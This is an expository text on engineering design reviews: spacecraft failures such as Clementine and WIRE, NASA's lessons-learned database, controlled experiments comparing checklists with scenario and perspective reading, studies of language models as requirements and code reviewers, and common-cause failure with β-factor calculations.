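An inspector comparing Genesis with its drawings would have found no mismatch, because the omission was in the drawings. The question about signs would have helped only if a reviewer had insisted on a physical test as the answer. A different lesson might have led reviewers to that test sooner. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) reproduces an entry, approved in October 1994, about the Mars Observer spacecraft, whose builders had reused designs from Earth satellites without properly checking that they suited a three-year flight between planets. The entry recommends a special review of every inherited design,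 covering each difference between its old and new uses. For Genesis, the move from one box to two was such a difference.

The second leading question is "How will last-minute configuration changes be verified?" After the factory tests, engineers still swap insulation blankets, connect plugs, update databases and remove dust covers, and the tests don't cover these changes. The Tethered Satellite System, which flew in 1992, was meant to reel out a satellite on a long cable from the Space Shuttle. A very late analysis showed that its deployment mechanism was too weak, so workers added a bolt at the launch site. Nobody checked this repair as carefully as the mechanism itself, and the engineer who had designed the mechanism was thousands of miles away and could not see how the bolt fitted. The bolt stuck out into the path of a moving nut and prevented the satellite from deploying.

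### Clementine and NEAR

NASA could have asked "Can the vehicle survive a computer crash?" about Clementine, a spacecraft launched in January 1994. Its computer froze immediately after commanding a thruster to fire. The watchdog, a safeguard meant to stop a thruster that fires for too long, was a program on the same computer, so it stopped too. The thruster used up the fuel, which ended the mission. Engineers had prepared software patches but had not sent them to the spacecraft.

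The water tank could have the same weakness. Suppose its designers program the controller never to run the pump for more than ten minutes. This limit protects the tank if the sensor fails. But if the program freezes while the pump is on, it can't enforce the limit, and only a separate timer in the pump's power line would stop the water.

Engineers working on the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) mission drew that conclusion from Clementine. They built the watchdog into the wiring so it would cut off a thruster even if the computer wasn't running. NEAR's computer later crashed in a similar way. The thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog immediately cut each firing short, and the spacecraft survived.

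Teams can rarely show that removing a weakness prevented a failure, because nobody can tell whether the failure would have happened otherwise. Here the same kind of crash happened on a second spacecraft, and the change visibly made the difference. This is evidence for learning from failures but not for the list of questions, because NEAR launched in 1996, before the bulletins began, and its engineers could remember the recent, dramatic loss of Clementine. A written question is more likely to matter to a team twenty years later, when no one on it has heard of Clementine.

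A computer needs more than a watchdog to survive a crash. Cheng and Smith want it to return to its last good state, restart without getting caught in endless resets, and recover when the power supply runs low. They also warn that the fault-handling software must not react wrongly to a false alarm, as it did on Ariane 501.

### Circuit breakers and explosive devices

The fourth question is "Is the circuit overcurrent protection adequate?" Fuses and circuit breakers protect equipment, but they can also disable it, as happened on the IMAGE satellite. Radiation tripped the circuit breaker for the satellite's only transponder, the radio that received commands, and cut off its power. The onboard software could have reset the breaker, but because of a design flaw the breaker still registered as on, so the software did not act. Ground controllers could not send a reset command either, because the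 radio was off.

IMAGE thus had both a single point of failure and a hidden fault in a protective device, like the faults that kept the take-off warnings from sounding at Detroit and Dallas.

The last of the five questions is "Can pyros cause unexpected damage?" Pyros are small explosive charges that open covers and valves or cut bolts. In March 1999 NASA launched the Wide-field Infrared Explorer (WIRE), a telescope that needed very cold coolant to work. The charges that released its cover required two signals, "arm" and "fire", so that one stray signal would not set them off. But a single chip issued both signals, and it briefly switched on all its outputs when it received power. The charges fired, the cover came off, and the coolant escaped into space during the first orbit. Ground tests had not revealed the problem because the test setup masked the chip's behaviour.

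Cheng and Smith call the shared chip a common design oversight. Unplanned firings have also killed people, including 21 in 2003, when a static discharge set off an unshielded igniter on a Brazilian rocket as workers prepared it for launch. The rocket had no device to contain an accidental ignition.

### Lessons that were already on record

NASA had already described the start-up behaviour of WIRE's chip in its "Application Notes", and a designer who had looked the chip up there could have learned that its outputs were unsafe at power-on.

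The first Athena rocket, launched in August 1995, failed in the same way as an earlier European rocket, Maxus. Hydraulic fluid drained from Maxus had caught fire and burned through a guidance cable, and the rocket crashed. Several other programmes responded by redesigning their drains or insulating their cables, but the Athena programme did neither. The exhaust plume ignited hydraulic oil that Athena had dumped overboard, and the fire damaged a control cable.

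These were not isolated cases. For five of the 22 launch vehicle failures in the company's tables, the description itself mentions an earlier occurrence of the same problem:

| Failure | Earlier occurrence |
|---|---|
| Atlas I, August 1992 | The same fault had stopped an engine from starting in April 1991 |
| Athena I, August 1995 | The Maxus fire |
| Titan IV, April 1999 | The taped connector had jammed on previous flights |
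| Athena II, April 1999 | An earlier flight had shown the same problem with the nose cone's connectors |
| Taurus, September 2001 | Debris had jammed the same kind of valve several times |

Five is a minimum, since a one-line description may omit a precedent. The five cases also involve different kinds of neglect. On Taurus, engineers knew about the jammed valves and accepted them because the valves had always happened to stick in harmless positions, so a checklist item would have given them no new information.

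People sometimes keep the lessons of a failure to themselves. In 1993 someone left a voltage-limiting part out of a meter for testing the firing circuit of the Orion rocket's motor. The meter ignited the motor, killing a technician. Two other facilities disclosed only after the accident became public that the same meter had set off their rockets too. The Aerospace Corporation also restricts its report with the 100 questions and the bulletins to US government agencies and their contractors.

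### Who used NASA's lessons database

NASA has run a central database of lessons, the Lessons Learned Information System, since the 1990s. Two audits examined how managers used it. After the two Mars losses of 1999, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers for its report *NASA* (2002). For its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General questioned the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011.

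| What managers reported | Share | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Had not known of the database before the survey | 27% | GAO |
| Had submitted no lesson in two years | 43% | GAO |
| Could not get the right lessons at the right time | 58% | GAO |
| Found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 53% | GAO |
| Had used the database on their project | 16 of 28 | Inspector General |
| Described it as useful | 6 of 28 | Inspector General |
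| Had contributed a lesson | 12 of 28 | Inspector General |

The auditors asked different questions in each audit, so the results cannot show whether use rose or fell over the decade. According to both audits, many managers ignored the system. One manager told the Inspector General's auditors that the team had found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

Much of the trouble was that relevant lessons were hard to find. In 2002 the database held more than 900 lessons on subjects from management to the causes of technical failures, and most concerned equipment that a given reader didn't work on. One official told GAO that going through them took about two weeks. Chao (2003), in *A Study of Technical Engineering Peer Reviews at NASA*, searched the database for "design review" and got 154 lessons. Many only named particular items to check in a future review of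 a similar system, so they were of little use to anyone building something else.

Old lessons also piled up because NASA did not recheck entries once they were in the database. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory was stricter with its own file. Its staff screened each incident for its effect on the mission and its relevance to current or future projects, and purged entries that no longer applied.

New lessons, however, came in slowly. NASA's facilities entered 265 from 2005 to 2010. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed 71 of them, at a steady pace, while the Johnson Space Center contributed six. Kennedy Space Center contributed 85, but 78 of those were Space Shuttle lessons that it entered in one year. Money does not explain the difference. Over three years the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and produced 35 lessons, or $2,000 each. The Glenn Research Center received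 about $470,000 and produced five, although part of that money paid for other knowledge-sharing work.

Managers gave better explanations, saying that nobody budgets for writing lessons down and that teams disband soon after launch. Some told GAO that colleagues kept quiet about mistakes for fear of looking like bad managers. NASA's rules did not help, because from 2007 they required lessons only at the end of a project, when the people who had made the early design decisions might have left.

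Auditors at the NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether the system was worth the $750,000 a year NASA spent on it. NASA's chief engineer replied that he thought it was a worthwhile investment, but agreed to work out a strategy for it.

Managers who rarely used the database may still have learned from past failures. Managers told GAO that they picked up lessons mainly from reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues, and 11 of the 28 managers in the later audit worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had its own process. Conversation works well while the people who remember a failure still work there. It would have helped WIRE's designers only if one of their colleagues happened to know that chip.

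### Searching with language models

*Automatic Recall of Software Lessons Learned for Software Project Managers* (2021) argues that if managers neglect lessons because they cannot find them, better search should help. It proposes using information-retrieval methods to bring relevant lessons to managers. It cites Li, presumably the Allen Li who signed GAO's report, for the claim that people overlooked NASA's database because it was hard to search, so the paper is not new evidence of the problem.

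Language models have since made it possible to ask questions in ordinary words. In *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026) built a system that covers more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and lessons-learned reports. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages that match the question and a language model then writes an answer based on them. The system proved effective in automated measurements and user trials, for people with and without technical training.

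Such a tool saves the two weeks of reading, but it is unclear whether designers who have it omit less, because it answers only the questions they think to ask. An engineer on WIRE who typed in "How does this chip behave when it powers up?" would probably have found the note, but an engineer suspicious enough to ask that had already nearly identified the problem. A tool that read the parts list and showed the note unprompted would work more like a checklist. Whether NASA should build language models into its lessons system, and how it would validate them, was still under discussion when Michael Bell of the Kennedy Space Center prepared *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned* (Bell, 2024).

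### The case against an exhaustive list

If each of the 20,000 anomalies had its own question, a reviewer spending five minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks. The company's 100 questions take a little over eight hours at the same pace, but they cover the anomalies only in general terms.

Some NASA engineers who write guidance on spacecraft electronics decided against an exhaustive checklist. They argued that missions differ too much, and technology changes too fast, for any list to cover every case. They also thought that a mechanical pass-or-fail test would rule out sound designs that its writers had not foreseen. Instead, they wrote guidelines on subjects such as clocks, resets and power supplies, with explanations and case studies for anyone who needed more detail. They still expected reviewers to check off the subjects one by one, so they objected more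 to the mechanical test than to lists as such.

In August 2013 Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, asked a mailing list of safety specialists to help with a checklist for NASA (*Critical Design Checklist*, Driscoll, 2013). The checklist was for designers who needed to establish whether a safety-critical design met its safety requirements. He too wanted to avoid mechanical answers. "Have you done ...?" makes it too easy to tick "yes", so his questions would begin "What have you done ...?" and require proof that it was enough. He invited readers to suggest the questions they would dread when presenting a design.

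That is a clever way to uncover weaknesses people would rather not mention. It also draws on what specialists happen to remember, and Driscoll wanted to finish within about a week. The Aerospace Corporation's questions, by contrast, came from written records of failures.

The replies were mostly very general. Martyn Thomas suggested six questions, beginning with whether the designers had stated the safety requirements completely and how they knew. He expected at least one "no" from any project and asked what Driscoll would do then. Peter Bishop wanted to know what else could keep the system safe if doubts about the design remained. Rae (2013), in *Critical Design Checklist*, proposed asking designers what they had assumed about how people would operate and maintain the system, and how anyone would notice if an assumption stopped being true. These questions would suit many designs, but the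 Genesis team could not have listed their assumption that the sensors' direction did not matter, because they did not know they had made it.

Rae also worried that a bare checklist loses the reasons behind its questions, and wanted an explanation with each one. The Aerospace Corporation's report comes close to this by printing the bulletins with the 100 questions. A reviewer who thinks "Has the analyst inspected the actual hardware?" is too obvious to bother with can read the bulletin about the satellite that overheated.

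Open questions also need a reviewer who can judge the answers. If a reviewer had asked WIRE's designers what they had done to prevent an accidental firing, they could have replied that firing required two separate signals. That answer sounds sufficient, and only a reviewer who traced both signals back to the same chip, and knew how such chips start up, would have rejected it.

A later study suggests that reviewers often lack this knowledge. In *Design Review Improvement Recommendations*, Covington, Hogan and colleagues (2015) examined design faults that had got past the final design review of US space projects. In a detailed set of 49 cases from manufacturers, they blamed inadequate design review for 60%, and in 72% of those the reviewers lacked the right skills. That is 21 cases, or about 43% of the total. (One passage applies the 72% to all the faults, which the study's own breakdown does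 not support.) Typically, the reviewers lacked a particular speciality. For example, no expert on radio circuit boards had reviewed a board with both digital and radio circuits.

These manufacturers already had databases of lessons learned. Covington, Hogan and colleagues (2015) write in *Design Review Improvements Product Overview* that it is "unreasonable" to expect a codified process to catch every fault. They also report that 21 of the 49 faults were in designs without a fully tested engineering model, a working version built before production. The designers judged that such a model would have revealed 19 of them. They made that judgement in hindsight, but rotating a unit during a test does reveal a sensor mounted sideways.

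Covington and colleagues want to keep checklists, which they think can make an experienced reviewer look at a problem differently. They recommend building the list from past reviews and updating it as technology changes. A project may drop items that do not apply, but it has to justify each omission, and the head of the review team can object. They also tell reviewers to look for deficiencies in the design, not to grade the checklist.

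One project manager told Chao that reviews can be "dangerous" because a team may assume that the review will catch everything. A long checklist could encourage the same assumption, since a design that has passed a thousand questions looks safer than one that has passed a hundred, even if both lists omit the question that mattered.

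## Controlled experiments with review checklists

Neither Lutz nor the Aerospace Corporation compared reviewers who had their questions with reviewers who didn't. Porter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, first with 48 graduate students and later with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker.

### Three ways to read a specification

Each team of three reviewers inspected two requirements specifications, a 24-page one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. The experimenters knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. All of these faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the experimenters adapted the documents to a standard format.

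After two lectures and a practice inspection, each reader spent up to two hours alone looking for faults. The team then met for up to two more hours, went through the requirements and agreed on a joint list of faults. Only faults on that list counted towards the team's detection rate, so any that a reader had noticed but the team dropped were excluded.

Ad hoc readers received only a short classification of faults that listed the four kinds of omission described earlier and four kinds of commission. Checklist readers also received about 30 questions, which the experimenters had collected from several industrial checklists and sorted under the same headings. All three readers on each checklist team used the whole list.

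On a scenario team, each reader followed a different written procedure. One looked for inconsistent descriptions of data, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

### What the teams found

The table gives the average share of known faults that the teams found.

| Document and readers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level, professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
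| Cruise control, professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Water level, students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Cruise control, students | 31% | 24% | 45% |

The students' checklist and ad hoc results did not differ significantly. The professionals did significantly worse with the checklist than without it. On the water-level document, their checklist teams found seven of the 42 faults, while the ad hoc teams averaged ten and the scenario teams 18.

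Surprisingly, the students outperformed the professionals in every column. The students were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each document consisted of tables in a formal notation, so they may have been more familiar with the material. Scenarios ranked above the other two methods in both groups.

Teams lost more faults in the meetings than they gained. Professional teams found new faults amounting to 5.0% of the known total, but lost 6.7% that a member had already found. The students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and colleagues suggest that teammates talked some readers out of a real fault, and that others forgot one or could not reconstruct it. A review meeting will probably not make up for hurried reading.

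### Turning a question into a procedure

Porter and colleagues had expected the checklist to do poorly. They argue that its questions are general, that it gives no method for answering them, and that readers with identical duties search some parts of a document several times and other parts not at all.

One question on their checklist asks whether the document specifies the range, type, rate, units and similar properties of each function's inputs and outputs. A reader of the tank's requirements might see that the controller reads the level in metres once a second, and tick the box. The experimenters wrote their procedures by replacing such questions with steps for answering them. The procedure for data has the reader take every item in the section on interfaces and write down its properties. For the tank's level reading, the result would look like this:

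| Property | Level reading |
|---|---|
| Class | Input |
| Data type | Number |
| Acceptable values | 0 to 3 metres |
| Value that signals a failure | ? |
| Units and rate | Metres, once a second |
| Initial value | ? |

The reader then checks whether any functional requirement uses the item in a way that conflicts with these properties. The two question marks correspond to gaps described earlier, the dead sensor and the old reading that the controller may use after a restart. As part of the same procedure, the reader checks whether a computed value can fall outside its acceptable range, as happened on Ariane 501.

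Without such steps, readers have to invent their own method. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, describe two extremes. A reader can go through the whole document once for each question, or read it once and answer all the questions afterwards. The first method is more thorough, but it was hardly possible in Porter and colleagues' experiment, where readers had two hours for thirty questions. That left four minutes per question, or ten seconds per page of the water-level document.

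This explains why a checklist might fail to help, but not why the professionals did worse with it. Perhaps answering the questions took time they would otherwise have spent following up their own suspicions. The result may also be partly due to chance, because the professionals carried out only four checklist inspections, and the same three teams did all of them. Detection rates also overlapped between methods. On the cruise control, one of the two scenario teams found 27% of the faults, the same as each ad hoc team.

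### What the experiment leaves open

Readers on the scenario teams had steps to follow and also divided the work. No team divided a checklist among its three members or had all three follow the same procedure, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the steps. If most of it came from the division, a project could get much of the benefit at no cost by giving each reviewer a third of its existing list.

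The documents were shorter than most industrial specifications, and companies more often write requirements in ordinary prose. The detection rates, including the 17%, combine omissions with faults of commission. The experimenters could count only the faults they had found themselves, so if the documents contained others, every team's true rate was lower than the one in the table.

After the experiment, Porter and colleagues applied the three scenario procedures themselves and estimated that these addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist did. Even so, the student teams with scenarios found 57% of the water-level faults, so they must have found some that none of their procedures was designed to reveal. Porter reported in a summary for the University of Maryland that scenario readers were better at finding the faults their procedure targeted and no worse at finding the rest.

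### Replications and perspective-based review

The same summary calls the study one of the most widely replicated in software engineering and describes the later results as consistent with it. This assessment, which is the experimenter's own, is too generous, because one of the replications it lists, by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio in 1997, found no advantage for scenarios. That replication did also find that meetings did not improve detection.

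Other researchers compared checklists with perspective-based review, in which each reader examines the requirements as someone who will have to use them later, such as a designer, a tester or a safety engineer. A reader taking the tester's role for the tank controller would try to plan a test for every situation the controller might meet, and might not know what result to expect when the sensor is unplugged.

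*On the Impact of the Model-Based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (Daun, Brings and Weyer, 2017) summarises these comparisons. Miller and colleagues had 50 students review requirements written in ordinary language and found perspectives more effective than a checklist. Basili and colleagues reported in 1996 that professional developers found significantly more defects with perspectives than with other techniques, and two later replications supported this result. As with the scenarios, though, readers who take different viewpoints also divide the work.

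Some experiments do favour checklists, at least over ad hoc reading. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. The paper also cites Rong and colleagues, who found evidence that checklists help guide students through code review.

Akinola and Osofisan's own experiment, by contrast, favoured reading without a checklist. They gave 20 final-year students a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. The ten without a checklist found an average of 45.6% of the errors, and the ten with one found 33.3%. Both groups raised about three false alarms per reader. Akinola and Osofisan report no significant difference in effectiveness, but their data are less favourable to the checklist than that conclusion suggests. A standard t-test on the 20 individual scores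 gives a probability of about 0.005 that chance alone would produce so large a gap.

These results depend heavily on the list, the document and the readers, most of whom were students. They provide little evidence that giving reviewers a list of questions reliably improves their reading.

### Security flaws in designs

Newer evidence comes from software security. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 19 flaws, many of them omissions, such as having no way to withdraw a user's access. Each entry has closed questions, and some also have steps to complete before answering them. To find missing authentication (a check that users are who they claim to be), the reader lists the people and systems outside the design, works out which valuable assets each can reach, and asks whether each route includes this check.

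Three master's students and three doctoral students applied all 19 entries to the design of a home-monitoring system, which had about 30 pages of documentation. Each took about two and a half hours. On average, they found 50.4% of the known flaws (range 40% to 64%), and 92.6% of the flaws they reported were real.

Half is a respectable rate for people working alone, since Porter and colleagues' figures are for teams of three. But nobody reviewed the design without the guidelines, so the experiment doesn't show what the guidelines added. Six people and one system are also a small basis for any estimate.

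Tuma and colleagues had told the readers to report a flaw whenever the documentation did not give enough information to rule it out. Of the 140 misses, 39 (28%) came from readers who noted that information was missing but then reported no flaw or did not say where it was. A design checklist should probably state that an item fails when the document lacks the information needed to check it.

### Security checklists in code review

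To test checklists, Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. After certain database errors, the program wrote the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long known how to break.

A control group received no special instructions. The other three groups were told that the experimenters were interested in security problems, and two of these also received a checklist that covered both flaws. The longer checklist had 22 questions, adapted from one that the security foundation OWASP publishes. The shorter had seven, all relevant to this code.

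| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus 7 tailored questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find a flaw. Of the 117 reviewers who were asked, 84 (72%) found at least one, compared with 8 of the 33 who were not (24%). The share who found a flaw was therefore three times as high among instructed reviewers, though Braz and colleagues describe them as eight times more likely to find one because they report a ratio of odds.

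Adding a checklist made no detectable difference. Detection of the MD5 flaw was seven percentage points higher with the tailored list, but with 41 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible for that flaw. For the logged password, reviewers told only to "look for security problems" did as well as those given seven questions written with that flaw in mind.

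The instruction can be seen as a checklist with one very general item, like "gravity" in Hallowell and Hansen's mnemonic. If so, the experiment shows that a single broad prompt can greatly help reviewers who would otherwise be thinking about something else. One uninstructed reviewer explained that they had been looking at the structure and readability of the code.

Reviewers who had a checklist and still missed MD5 most often gave lack of knowledge as the reason. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A question about weak encryption can't help someone who thinks the encryption is strong, but an item that named MD5 as broken would have helped. Other participants read the checklist only after finishing, or ignored it. The form also let them answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", which Driscoll wanted to avoid in his NASA checklist.

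Security checklists may help more while developers are writing the program. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Smarjov of products that outside hackers tested for rewards. The hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new weakness if the developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. Teams that follow a checklist may also be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

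### Language models as checklist reviewers

A language model can apply every question on a long checklist to every requirement within minutes, so no item has to be skipped for lack of time. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the model then recognises the faults.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 13 requirements for a small robotic arm on the International Space Station. The models judged each requirement against seven criteria from the handbook of INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers. The criteria included whether the requirement was necessary, complete and unambiguous. Three human evaluators had already agreed on the correct answers. Each model did the task 100 times, and the table gives median results for four of them. A false alarm means the model reported a problem where the evaluators saw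 none.

| Model | Released | Problems found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 11% |

Claude Opus 4.7 found anywhere from 13% to 50% of the problems, depending on the run. Shefa and colleagues stress that it never identified an unnecessary requirement and was erratic on incomplete ones, but these results are weak evidence of its general ability because their published rates imply that only one of the 13 requirements was unnecessary and only two were incomplete. The test for completeness also covered only whether each requirement contained enough information, not whether a whole requirement, such as the response to a dead sensor, was missing from the set.

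The models did better on 20 much poorer requirements, which student teams had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the problems, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. All the models used a simple prompt without examples, and stronger models have appeared since April 2026, so these rates describe only those models with that prompt.

False alarms matter more as documents get better. If a share *p* of the items have a real problem, the reviewer detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then:

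share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*)

In the robotic arm's requirements, *p* was about 0.26, and about half of Claude Opus 4.7's flags were wrong (*d* = 0.33, *f* = 0.11). If only one item in ten had a problem and the rates stayed the same, three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. An engineer who has to dismiss three false alarms for each real problem found may soon stop reading the flags carefully.

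In code review, the share of rejections that are false alarms also depends on how common faults are. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on short functions. With a prompt that asked for a verdict, an explanation and a proposed fix, 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code if one function in ten were faulty, but 12.1% if three in ten were. Asking for the verdict alone produced fewer false alarms. Verdicts were also unstable, with 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs changing to acceptances when the experimenters asked again.

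None of these figures shows what a checklist adds, because the models did not review the same material without one. Seifert and colleagues made that comparison in *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?* (2025). They repeated an older experiment on requirements documents with GPT-4-Turbo in place of students, and prompted it to read ad hoc, with a checklist or from a given perspective. The model reported few problems, and its findings hardly changed with the prompt and rarely matched the sample solution. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

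In practice, a reviewer would more likely use a model as an assistant. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students inspect the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT (using models from 2024 and 2025) and once without. The students had a list defining nine kinds of problem, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers, with examples. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real problems found with the share of reported problems that are real, was about 8% lower with ChatGPT, and the work took just as long. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped, so the loss is not certain. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between the two sessions, and those who began with it by about 7%, which suggests that the latter group learned less from the exercise.

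A person and a model who review separately may do better. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of problems in user interfaces, human inspectors found 56.7% of the problems, Gemini found 43.3%, and together they found 84.3%. If their misses had been independent, as in the earlier example of two examiners, the expected combined figure would have been about 75%, so the two tended to notice different problems. This result may not apply to missing requirements, however, because reviewers can't see them on a screen as they can an interface.

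Models do much better when they are shown where the possible fault is. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used them to judge warnings from programs that scan code for bugs. The best method was correct about 93% to 94% of the time, but it could not find bugs that the scanner had missed. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models challenged wrong items far more readily than they noticed missing ones. The result also suggests that models could be used in design review to check whether the clause an engineer cites answers the checklist's question.

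### Why good coverage can go with poor detection

Lutz's comparison with spacecraft errors suggested that lists built from past errors can have high coverage, but the professionals with a checklist found only about one fault in six. These results are compatible because coverage is only the first factor in the formula given earlier.

In Porter and colleagues' experiment, the checklist addressed most of the known faults. If it covered 90% of them, a professional team that found 17% of the faults had about a 0.19 chance (0.17 / 0.9) of both examining the right item and seeing a covered fault. Braz and colleagues' tailored list covered both flaws, but reviewers still missed the logged password more than half the time. Listing an item did not ensure that someone would use it well, as in surgery, where hospitals recorded checks that teams had not carried out.

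Professionals found about twice as many faults with the scenarios as with the checklist, even though the scenarios had roughly half the coverage. Adding questions is therefore a poor way to improve a checklist that reviewers already struggle to answer. It would probably be better to give the steps for answering each existing question and state what the reviewer must write down.

Hare and colleagues' hazard tool did help designers, but unlike a question such as "Are the requirements mutually consistent?", its illustrations gave them something to compare directly with the drawing in front of them.

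Procedures take more work than questions, however. Three procedures, with one reader each, covered only about half of what the checklist did, and covering the rest at the same level of detail might take three more readers or another two hours from each of the first three. Porter and colleagues also suspected that each organisation would have to write its own procedures. A team with a thousand requirements can't do that much work for every one, so it has to decide which omissions would be dangerous enough to justify a procedure.

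## Scored checklists for common-cause failure

A team that can write procedures for only a few omissions could reasonably start with those that disable several safeguards at once. Machine designers already have a checklist for this problem, known as common-cause failure. Unlike the lists described so far, it gives points for each precaution and sets a pass mark for the total.

### Why duplicated channels fail together

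Duplication is the usual remedy for dependence on a single sensor, a weakness of the Boeing 737 MAX. The tank's designers could build two channels, each with its own sensor, logic and switch, and each able to stop the pump by itself. If one channel fails, the other still prevents an overflow, unless the same cause disables both.

Many causes can make both channels fail together. If both controllers share a cabinet and its fan stops, both may overheat. A technician may calibrate both sensors against the same faulty gauge. Two signals that look separate on paper may come from one part, as WIRE's "arm" and "fire" signals did. A blown fuse in a shared power supply is dangerous only if the channels need power to stop the pump. If the pump's switch needs power to stay closed, the blown fuse stops the pump, which is inconvenient but safe.

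Duplicated software is especially vulnerable to common-cause failure. Two identical relays will probably wear out at different times, but two copies of a program with the same input will fail in the same way, as on Ariane 501. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes several other cases. NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain, kept a second flight-data server ready in case the first stopped. A hidden fault shut down the first server, and the second, which ran the same software, shut down too. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the thrust reversers, the automatic brakes and the spoilers that help slow the aircraft. They braked manually and stopped about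 30 feet before the end of the runway.

The NASA guide *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) defines common-cause failure to include any "violation of independence assumptions". Ashmore and colleagues point out that designers usually make such assumptions without stating them.

### How β changes the calculation

Engineers describe the shared part of the risk with β, the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate of λ per hour, both fail together at a rate of βλ.

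Suppose that λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour for each of the tank's channels, or one dangerous failure in about 114 years. A technician tests both channels once a year (T = 8,760 hours) and repairs any fault. The chance that a given channel fails during the year is λT, or 0.00876. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail is (λT)². Dividing by the T hours in the year gives the hourly rate:

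λ²T = (10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁹

With a shared part, the formula becomes:

rate of losing both channels ≈ ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

| β | Independent double failures per hour | Shared failures per hour | Total per hour | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 0.5% | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 times |
| 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
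| 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |

A designer who counts only independent failures therefore underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about three if β is 2% and about twelve if β is 10%.

The same designer will also choose the wrong remedy. When β is 2%, testing every month instead of every year lowers the system's failure rate by only about a quarter. The independent part falls to a twelfth, but the shared part stays at 2 × 10⁻⁸ because both channels fail at the same moment, so no test can detect the first failure before the second. A calculation without β includes only the independent part, and so wrongly shows the system becoming twelve times as safe.

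The formula treats λ as constant, although parts wear out, and it works only when λT is small. It also assumes that the yearly test finds every fault, that repairs take no time and that a shared cause always disables both channels at once. But heat might disable one controller a week before the other, and a test in that week would find the first failure before the second happened. The result is the rate at which the tank loses its protection, which is higher than the rate of overflows because an overflow also requires the pump to fail to stop in the normal way.

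### From a list of measures to a number

To use the formula, designers need a value for β. According to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), it is virtually impossible to calculate one precisely for a particular control system, especially early in the design, when the value would be most useful. Standards writers have therefore listed precautions against the known causes of shared failure and assigned points to each.

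The longer list is in Part 6 of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. According to Hauke and colleagues, the designer collects points for measures grouped by cause and converts the total into a β between 0.5% and 10%. The tank would lose both channels about eight times as often at 10% as at 0.5%.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, has a shorter checklist of eight measures. European machine builders can choose between this standard and one other for this purpose, according to Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text that uses the standard's 2023 edition. A free guide to that edition from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives each measure the same points as Hauke and colleagues' guide to the 2015 edition.

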